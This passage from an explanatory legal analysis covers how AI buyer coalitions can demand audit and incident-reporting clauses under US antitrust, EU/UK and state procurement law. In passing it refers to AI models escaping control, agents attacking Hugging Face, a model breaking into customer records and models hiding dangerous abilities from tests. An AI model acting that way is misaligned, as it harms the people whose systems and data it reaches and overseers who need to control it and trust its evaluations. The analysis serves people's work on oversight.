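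Universities buying AI for their own staff and students could make the same argument, but letting a rival developer help run the campaign would weaken it. A coalition might offer its combined business to the first developer that accepts an audit clause. If that developer had encouraged the universities to drop its competitors, the plan would look much more like the kind of boycott that Boyle thought X had failed to allege. The coalition could reduce this risk by letting every developer qualify on the same terms.

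The ruling may be overturned, because X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The federation settled with X on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*), but the appeal continues against ten advertisers. The Justice Department has taken X's side, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The advertisers have asked the court to uphold the dismissal (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). No decision is known as of early December 2026.

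The law professor John Yun supports X in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026). He argues that a boycott can be illegal even if no competitor of the victim is behind it. When members of an association negotiate jointly to get better terms from a trading partner, they harm that partner, as in the dentists' and trial lawyers' cases. An AI buying coalition fits that description quite well, so a ruling that accepted Yun's argument would make it easier for a developer to sue.

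The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* supports neither side. The institute thinks Boyle confused whether X suffered the kind of loss that lets it sue with whether the boycott harmed competition. It thinks X did suffer that kind of loss if the advertisers' combined buying power unlawfully shut it out, but takes no view on whether the boycott harmed competition. If the Fifth Circuit agrees with the institute, a developer could more easily get into court but would still have to show harm to competition, which would be hard against universities that supply 0.15% of its revenue.

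GARM shut down within days of being sued, so its later win in court did not save it. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary very hostile to X, attributes the shutdown to the cost of litigation and a congressional investigation. A small coalition of universities could just as easily collapse long before a judge ruled in its favour. Before making any demands, it should find out whether its members' insurance covers antitrust claims.

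### The orders against advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has pursued the agencies that buy advertising for brands. In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of adopting a common "Brand Safety Floor" through GARM and another trade body. All three settled at once. Havas later accepted a similar order, and the FTC reports that a federal court has approved all four orders. Omnicom and IPG, the other two of the six largest agencies, had been under an order since their merger settlement in September 2025.

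The FTC's theory differs from X's. Agencies compete to sell their services to brands, partly by offering better or cheaper tools for avoiding unsuitable content. The FTC alleged that a common minimum standard ended that competition and cut off money to websites with disfavoured political views. Proskauer's *FTC Focus* notes that the complaint quotes a trade-association official who said that "media agencies have to put competition aside" on brand safety. Anyone who sues a coalition of AI buyers will search its members' emails for similar statements.

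Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* objects that brands, not agencies, decide where their advertisements may appear. If so, a common minimum standard would restrict competition less than the FTC claims, because each brand could still set its own. No court has ruled on this argument because the agencies settled without a trial. Only one commissioner voted on the complaint, as the other was recused.

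An AI coalition can learn most from what the advertising agencies may still do. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP's media business for ten years from agreeing with its competitors to restrict business with a publisher over its news or political content. The business may still follow a client's own blacklist, even a political one, but may not offer that list to another client.

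University members of a coalition are more like the brands, because they choose AI for their own use, while hospital purchasing groups are more like the agencies. Premier and Vizient both sell purchasing services to hospitals, so if they agreed to require a certain clause in every AI contract they negotiate, the FTC could argue that hospitals had lost the choice between a stricter group and a more lenient one. Either group could safely adopt the clause on its own.

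The antitrust risk also depends on a clause's subject. The WPP order covers political viewpoints, journalistic standards and diversity commitments, and a duty to report escaped models involves none of these. A common rule against "misinformation" or political bias in chatbots would be much closer to what the FTC challenged. Officials' power to pursue such cases is limited, however. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* points out that courts have blocked some state investigations of Media Matters, a group that criticised X, partly because they found a motive to retaliate. How far the Constitution protects ideological boycotts from government action remains unsettled.

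### What official guidance remains

American hospitals once had clear guidance on joint purchasing. In a policy statement of 1996, the Justice Department and the FTC wrote that they would not normally challenge a purchasing group that passed two tests:

- The group's purchases made up less than 35% of all sales of the product in the relevant market. A group below that level was unlikely to have enough power to force prices down artificially.
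- The jointly bought products cost each competing member less than 20% of its total revenue. If hospitals shared most of their costs, they might find it easier to fix their own prices.

A university with revenue of $500 million that pays $500,000 for AI spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, far below the 20% limit. Whether the group passes the 35% test depends on how a court defines the market. The 200 fictional universities spend $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of worldwide business spending on AI. But they might easily account for more than 35% of the AI subscriptions sold to American universities, and a developer that sued would probably argue for that narrower market.

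The statement also recommended that members be free to buy outside the group, that an independent person negotiate for them, and that this person keep each member's communications confidential from the others. These precautions are still sensible, but the statement no longer offers any protection because the Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023 and the FTC did so that July.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 because they no longer considered the guidelines reliable (the law firm Wiley Rein's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*). The guidelines, issued in 2000, had included "safety zones" that made enforcement more predictable, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should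 cover. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement is known to have appeared since.

New guidance might not favour a coalition that wants to delay a model's release. The law firm Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* connects the agencies' review with the administration's interest in keeping the United States dominant in AI. For now, a coalition has to rely on the cases. It can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the coalition's plan. A favourable letter would reassure cautious members but would not stop a developer from suing.

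### Exemptions for public buyers

Public bodies have some protection that private ones lack. The Sherman Act does not apply to federal agencies. The Supreme Court established in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that a state can also replace competition with its own policy. If a legislature orders every state department to buy only audited AI, a developer cannot challenge the order as an antitrust conspiracy.

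Cities and public hospitals share this immunity only if state law clearly shows that the state meant to displace competition. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia public hospital authority's general power to buy hospitals did not authorise it to eliminate a competitor. An ordinary power to sign contracts is therefore unlikely to protect a city that joins a boycott. Some courts count state universities as part of the state itself, while others look for a clear state policy.

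The Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984 protects cities, counties and school districts more dependably. Nobody can recover antitrust damages from them, though a court can still order them to stop violating the law.

Private universities and hospitals usually have neither protection. They would share a state's immunity only if they were carrying out a clear state policy under the active supervision of state officials. Joining a coalition alongside a public university does not meet that test. Stanford could therefore face triple damages for an agreement even if its public partners owed nothing. It also could not rely on a 1938 law that lets nonprofit hospitals, universities and libraries accept special prices on supplies for their own use, because that law is only an exception to the rules on price discrimination.

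A state could protect public and private universities from antitrust liability by passing a statute that requires them to negotiate safety terms together and requires officials to approve the result. Public universities would still have to obey procurement law, which limits what they may demand.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law is clearer about joint purchasing. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines distinguish a genuine purchasing group from a buyer cartel, whose members secretly coordinate what they will pay while each deals with the supplier separately. A group can protect itself by putting its arrangement in writing and telling suppliers that it is negotiating for its members.

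The guidelines treat a group as unlikely to have market power if its members' combined share is no more than 15% both in the market where they buy and in the market where they sell. Universities would therefore have to count their share of teaching or paid research as well as of AI purchases. A group above 15% in either market needs a closer assessment but isn't automatically illegal.

The Commission also accepts that a purchasing group may threaten to break off talks or temporarily stop buying unless it gets better terms. It does not usually treat such a threat as illegal in itself, and assesses the threat's effects as part of the whole arrangement. European coalitions therefore have much less reason than American ones to worry that walking out will break the law.

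Many public buyers in Europe may not need the 15% rule. In *FENIN v Commission* (2006), suppliers of medical goods complained about the bodies that ran Spain's health service. The EU's highest court held that an organisation is not acting as a business when it buys goods for a non-economic activity, such as free public health care. A state-funded university could argue that the same is true when it buys AI for ordinary teaching. A private hospital could not make this argument, and a public university might lose the protection for AI it uses in paid consultancy.

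The UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued its own guidance in 2023, with a similar 15% benchmark and the same distinction between purchasing groups and buyer cartels. British courts generally follow EU decisions from before Brexit, including *FENIN*. But in 2002 a British tribunal treated a Belfast health trust as a business when it bought places in private care homes, and British universities now depend heavily on tuition fees. The universities would be wise to stay within the guidance and not assume they are exempt.

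### The suit over an AI slowdown

Developers also face an antitrust claim. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, mainly on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to rivals doing so together because, they say, subscribers would get a worse product for their money. The case is eleven weeks old, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

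The claim concerns sellers that allegedly agreed to limit what they sell, which is much closer to a traditional cartel than customers asking for an audit. But a court might find that a coalition had organised such an agreement among developers if it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each to delay a risky model, and each accepted only because the coalition promised that the other two would delay as well. In a similar case, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs by assuring each that its competitors would do the same. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was an illegal boycott. A coalition should negotiate such restrictions with each developer separately and never pass one developer's plans to another.

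AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

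Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance or prompt business review letters. One said industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, given the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and argues that existing law already lets developers work together on safety in several ways.

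An exemption written for developers might not cover their customers, but the doubt about whether safety can be weighed against competition applies to both. A coalition has a stronger antitrust defense if it can show that its clause helps buyers compare products or saves them money.

### Five designs in order of risk

No court has ruled on a coalition that demanded AI safety terms, so any ranking of coalition designs has to draw on cases from other markets. The ranking below applies to American buyers that have no antitrust exemption.

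| Design | What members agree to do | Risk | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared questionnaire | Ask the same questions and decide alone | Very low | Keep prices and buying plans out of the shared answers |
| Voluntary template | Start from the same clauses, which each may change | Low | Let members drop a clause without explaining why |
| Joint contract with free exit | Negotiate as one while staying free to buy elsewhere | Low to moderate, rising with market share | Use an independent negotiator and keep members' own talks confidential |
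| Common minimum terms | Refuse any contract that lacks the agreed clause | Moderate to high | Cover only technical safety, accept equivalent safeguards and allow exceptions |
| Joint boycott | Stop buying from a developer until it gives in | High, and highest if the demand includes a lower price | Leave the decision to each member, or get state authorisation and supervision |

Even the questionnaire can create an antitrust problem if a developer's answers reach its rivals. A developer might tell hospitals when it plans to release a model, and a rival developer that belonged to the same group could adjust its own plans in response. The group should publish the answers that are suitable for everyone and share the rest only with buyers.

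If a coalition uses a template, its clauses must be voluntary in practice as well as in name. In an exhibit to X's complaint, quoted by Techdirt, GARM's leader told an advertiser that GARM made no recommendations and that each member decided for itself. Such messages make a conspiracy harder to prove. A coalition would undo their effect if it circulated a list of members that had signed without the safety clause and asked them to explain why.

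A joint contract restricts members more but has a better justification, because members share the cost of negotiation and inspection. Promising to buy a minimum amount makes their offer more attractive to a developer. The antitrust risk grows if they also promise to buy only from that developer, especially if they are a large part of the market. A clause that extends the best terms to every member is usually lawful, though a developer might complain that it discourages discounts.

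Common minimum terms are riskier because they control what members may sign even when they negotiate separately. A pledge that takes effect once 150 universities have signed it carries this risk, even if joining is voluntary. If the pledge required an annual inspection by METR, a small developer that could not arrange one might still be able to offer an equally good test by another organisation. A university that turned that developer away would struggle to explain how doing so improved safety. The pledge should therefore describe the result members want and let any competent inspector confirm it. It should also expire after two or three years, so that members have to reconsider whether the restriction is still necessary.

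The Fair Food Program's automatic penalty is closest to a boycott, although each buyer agrees to it with the farmworkers' organisation rather than with the other buyers. Separate agreements like these might not protect universities, because courts can infer an agreement among companies when each joins a plan knowing that it will work only if the others join too. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court drew that inference about film distributors that had all received the same letter from a cinema chain. An automatic deduction from fees would be safer than an automatic halt to purchases, because the developer would have accepted the deduction in its own contract.

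A large university system can stop buying from a supplier without making an agreement with any other buyer. The University of California's ten campuses belong to one legal body, so American law would ordinarily have treated their refusal to renew with Elsevier as one buyer's decision. California State University can cancel ChatGPT every year, and it could likewise do so for all its campuses as a single buyer.

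## What procurement law and federal pre-emption let public buyers demand

California State University could drop ChatGPT on all its campuses with little antitrust risk, but as a public body it is limited in what it can demand from the next supplier. Procurement law restricts how public buyers choose a supplier and what conditions they may set. In the United States, federal law can also override (pre-empt) a state's conditions if the state is really using them to regulate companies. These limits mostly don't apply to private universities and hospitals, so a coalition of public and private buyers may agree on a demand that its public members cannot legally make.

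### How public bodies buy together in the EU

Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, covers government departments and most universities and hospitals that depend mainly on public money. These buyers may run a joint competition or buy through a central purchasing body that awards contracts for others to use. They can do either across borders, so Swedish and German hospitals could buy AI under the same contract.

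Many joint purchases use a framework agreement, which fixes the terms for later orders and normally lasts no more than four years. Only buyers identified in the original call for bids may use it, so members have to commit early. A university that waits to see whether the others win an audit clause could be excluded until the agreement ends.

Public buyers also cannot promise their business to the first developer that accepts an audit, because they must publish their terms and treat all bidders equally. But they can make the audit compulsory, so a developer that refuses cannot win. If nobody submits a suitable bid, they generally have to hold a new competition before awarding the contract on much easier terms. This rule makes it harder for nervous members to drop the audit requirement quietly, though their staff might go months without the product.

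A buyer can instead award points for accepting the audit, but this is much weaker. Suppose 70 of 100 points depend on price and 10 on the audit, and two developers score equally on everything else. One accepts the audit and bids €1 million, while the other refuses and bids €800,000. A common formula multiplies the 70 price points by the lowest bid divided by the developer's own bid. The first developer therefore gets 56 points for price and 10 for the audit, and the second wins with all 70 points for price.

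### The link to the subject matter

Whichever method buyers choose, their conditions must be linked to the "subject matter" of the contract, meaning the thing they are buying. These conditions can cover how the supplier makes the product, even if the process leaves no trace in it.

Two decisions of the EU's highest court show the limits of the required link to the contract. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), the Austrian government was buying electricity and gave bidders points for the renewable power they could supply beyond what it expected to use. The court held that this criterion was not linked to the contract because the extra power would go to other customers. In *Commission v Netherlands* (2012), a Dutch province was buying coffee machines and supplies. The court accepted that a buyer could reward fair-trade ingredients, but rejected the province's vague demand that suppliers be sustainable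 and socially responsible businesses. According to the preamble to the 2014 directive, buyers may not set conditions about "general corporate policy".

These rules treat three of a coalition's likely demands very differently.

**Testing the model supplied** is clearly linked to the contract. A hospital could probably also ask for records of how the developer trained and tested that model, since training is how the developer makes it. Any such demand must still be proportionate to the contract's value. A town that spends €20,000 a year on AI could hardly insist on a team of six inspectors for four months, like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, but 200 universities buying together might. Pooling can therefore widen what buyers may legally ask for, as well as strengthen their bargaining position.

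Whether a public buyer can require a developer to report incidents at other customers probably depends on the model involved. If the model that drafts a hospital's notes breaks into another customer's records, the hospital has a direct interest in knowing. An incident involving a model the hospital does not use looks more like the surplus electricity in the Austrian case. The safest wording would cover any serious incident involving the supplied model or a close variant, wherever it happened. Such a clause would usually not cover escapes by unreleased models.

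A public buyer cannot require a developer to have a company-wide safety policy simply because responsible companies should have one. It could ask the developer to follow its own published policy when training, testing and updating the model covered by the contract. Because developers often test a whole family of models in the same way, this narrower duty might still influence their wider practice. The EU's model contract clauses avoid the problem by covering only the purchased system.

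Public buyers can take a bidder's wider behaviour into account only by excluding it for grave professional misconduct that makes its integrity questionable, if they can prove the misconduct. The bidder can become eligible again by compensating for the harm, cooperating with investigators and preventing a repeat. Concealing a serious break-in might get a developer excluded, but merely declining to adopt a safety policy would not.

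### The proposed EU regulation

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Public Procurement Act that would apply directly in every member state. According to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, the Act would give public buyers more freedom to negotiate with bidders. That could help a coalition find out, before it fixes the final terms, which parts of an audit clause a developer objects to.

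The proposal would also make it easier to set conditions on how a supplier makes its product. An earlier draft accepted indirect as well as direct links to the subject matter of the contract, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*. But buyers still could not make demands about general corporate policy. *The proposed EU Procurement Act*, an analysis by the Swedish human rights group Swedwatch, points out that the text does not settle whether this ban covers a general policy that also governs how a company carries out a particular contract. Swedish regions have asked suppliers for such policies for years, but Swedwatch fears that less confident buyers will avoid doing so in case a supplier sues. The same question would arise if a buyer asked for an AI developer's safety policy.

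Buyers would normally have to give quality at least 30% of the weight when comparing bids, though they could still choose on price alone if they explained how they would ensure quality. As Swedwatch notes, quality covers many things, including innovation and a preference for European suppliers, so safety might get very little of that 30%.

Under the proposal, buyers could also accept labels as proof that a product has the social, environmental or other qualities they require, according to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026). If independent inspectors created a safety label for AI models, a small hospital could ask for it without having to judge the test results itself.

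The proposal is not yet law. It was before the European Parliament and the member states' Council in late October, according to FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), and adoption is unlikely before late 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Buyers planning a contract for 2027 should therefore follow the existing directive.

### When an American state stops acting as a customer

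American states and cities have their own procurement statutes, which usually require open competition too. Federal law sometimes stops a state from using its purchases to influence companies, and three Supreme Court decisions largely establish when it does.

If a company broke federal labour law three times within five years, Wisconsin refused to buy from it for three years. One such company, Gould, had committed its violations at divisions outside Wisconsin. The state argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, as any customer may. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided who should punish violations of labour law and how, and Wisconsin was adding its own punishment.

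Seven years later, in *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court allowed a Massachusetts water authority to require contractors cleaning up the harbor to accept an agreement with the building unions. The agreement included a promise not to strike for ten years. The Court held that the authority was acting as a customer. It wanted to finish its own project without delay, and a private owner could have made the same demand.

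In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that generally let state agencies buy from companies doing business in Burma only if every other acceptable bid was more than 10% higher. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress adopted its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Court found that the state law interfered with the president's freedom to do so. A state purchasing rule can therefore become unlawful if Congress later legislates on the same subject.

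Federal appeals courts have turned these decisions into a more practical test. In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), the court asked whether the government was pursuing its own interest in buying efficiently, and whether the condition was narrow enough to rule out a wider policy goal. The table applies that test to invented AI examples, none of which a court has ruled on.

| Subject | The state acts more like a customer | The state acts more like a regulator |
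|---|---|---|
| Testing | Its staff test the model they will use | It boycotts any developer that sells an untested model to anyone |
| Incidents | It must hear within 72 hours if the model it uses escapes control | It boycotts any developer that another government has fined for late reporting |
| Safety policy | The developer must follow its policy when updating the state's model | The developer must get the state's approval for a policy covering all its models |

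A public buyer does not automatically become a regulator when it buys with a public purpose in mind. In 2007 the federal appeals court for California let the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency require state and local bodies to buy cleaner vehicles for their own fleets. The rules were meant to reduce pollution, but they governed what those bodies bought. A state could similarly order its hospitals to buy only AI that had passed a safety test.

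At least some of the demands in the right-hand column are legal today. Pre-emption requires a federal law that conflicts with the state's rule, and Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. If it did, these demands would be the first to be pre-empted. They could also violate the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber on condition that buyers process it within the state. Four justices concluded that Alaska could not use its position as a seller to control what happened afterwards in a separate market. A state that used a ChatGPT contract to control what OpenAI sold to customers in Texas would invite a similar objection.

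This creates a difficulty for coalitions seeking state-action immunity from antitrust law. Immunity requires the state to adopt a policy and supervise it, but to avoid pre-emption the state is better off behaving like an ordinary customer. A statute requiring public universities to buy AI together could probably secure immunity and avoid pre-emption. One that also forced private universities to join would look much more like regulation.

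### What the federal drive against state AI laws leaves alone

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The president cannot override state laws by order, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) explains. The order instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

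The order also told White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. The proposal must exempt otherwise lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). A leaked draft lacked this exemption, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025).

The order's exception for state procurement protects states less than it first appears to. It limits only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress, which can ignore the proposal. The order does not expressly protect purchasing rules from the task force or from the threat to broadband money. A court might also decide that a rule is not "procurement" if a state uses its purchases to punish a developer's behaviour elsewhere.

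Congress had still not passed the proposed law by early December 2026, so state purchasing rules were in a fairly strong legal position if they concerned what the state itself used.

### California's vendor order

On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which describes public purchasing as one of the most powerful tools governments have for shaping markets. Its instructions are more modest, giving two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights.

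A vendor that explained its safeguards would not necessarily have to improve them. The order also does not mention audit access, incidents in a developer's laboratory or limits on releasing a model, although the departments could recommend certifications on other subjects. *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "legally modest", and Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that it does not require agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

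A second instruction dealt with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, as Alston & Bird explain. California's chief information security officer is to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. California is acting as a customer here, because it is choosing its own suppliers without restricting the Pentagon's choice.

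The third instruction carries more legal risk. Newsom asked for reforms to stop the state from contracting with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". That resembles Wisconsin's rule in *Gould*, especially if a company lost its California contracts because a court in another state found that an unrelated product broke federal law. California could reply that *Gould* depended on the unusually exclusive federal system for labour disputes, and that a company's privacy record shows whether it can be trusted with residents' data. Its case would be stronger if it barred only companies whose violations affected the work they wanted to do for the state.

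Competitors might help to enforce such a ban. Pillsbury points out that a losing bidder could challenge a contract by arguing that the state should have excluded the winner. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have an incentive to watch each other's compliance. But the ban, as the order describes it, would do little for safety. If a court found that OpenAI had failed to secure the agents that attacked Hugging Face, that would not necessarily be a violation of privacy or civil liberties.

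#### What California has put into practice

The 120 days ended on 28 July, which was only the deadline for recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* had predicted that the new standards would control access to the state's business from that date, but no new certification is known to have taken effect by early December.

California's older rules on buying AI require bidders to disclose generative AI that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract, or risk disqualification. The state can then add special terms or reject the bid as too risky (California Department of General Services' *Solicitations*). Nobody may change those special terms without the state's approval (State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*). This stops vendors from negotiating weaker terms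 with individual departments, but a department that wants a stronger audit clause also needs approval.

The state has also negotiated contracts for AI office tools that cities and counties can use. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out how buyers assess the risk. State departments must complete the assessment themselves and, if they find the risk low, keep it on file without sending it to the technology department. High-risk uses require a consultation first. Local governments are encouraged, but not required, to assess the risk. The risk level depends on how the buyer will use the tool, so using ChatGPT to polish memos can count as low-risk regardless of what OpenAI's unreleased models have done.

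#### From buying to regulating

By September, Newsom had turned to direct regulation. After the summer's hacking incidents, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on requiring large developers to host independent inspectors in their laboratories, submit their safety reports for verification, and build a "kill switch" for their models. It also asked whether the state should make them report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

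The recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and let officials order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

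These are the company-wide duties that are hard to impose through a purchasing rule. But the state would be acting openly as a regulator, so it could not defend the law by claiming to be a customer. The procurement exception in Trump's order would not help either. Newsom's proposals would still need legislation.

### Regulation by contract

Some scholars object to making public policy through purchasing at all. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that when a government buys a machine-learning system, it also adopts the designers' choices, such as which errors matter most. An agency making those choices itself would normally have to consult experts, hear from the public and explain its reasons. If it treats the system as an ordinary purchase, it skips much of this process, and the vendor may be the only expert involved.

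The same objection applies to safety clauses. A purchasing officer who can compare laptop prices may not know whether a test would reveal that a model was hiding dangerous abilities. Voters did not choose that officer and may never see the contract. Bloomberg Government's commentator saw it as a strength of California's order that companies could not lobby against its certifications or weaken them in committee. But the public and independent experts can also use those stages to point out mistakes.

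In the main reply, *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann argue that agencies can put terms on transparency and responsible use into their contracts without waiting for new legislation. Agencies are also responsible for the tools they use, so a hospital that sets no conditions has still made a decision about safety.

The events of 2026 only partly support this reply. The General Services Administration took about seven months to get from a first draft to a clause in new federal contracts, while Congress passed nothing comparable. California's bill on independent AI verification took much longer, from its introduction in February 2025 to Newsom's signature in September 2026. But an order to consider new contract terms can stall too. The verification bill became law, while the certifications in the purchasing order are not known to exist.

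GSA took public comments on both drafts of the federal clause, which shows that purchasing need not happen in private. A coalition of public buyers could also publish its clauses for comment, have independent specialists write the tests, and set a date to reconsider them.

Legislation can also supply some of the expertise that purchasing officers lack. California must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Once the state has approved some of these organisations, a public hospital could require a report from one of them on the model it is buying, without having to decide for itself who is competent to inspect the model.
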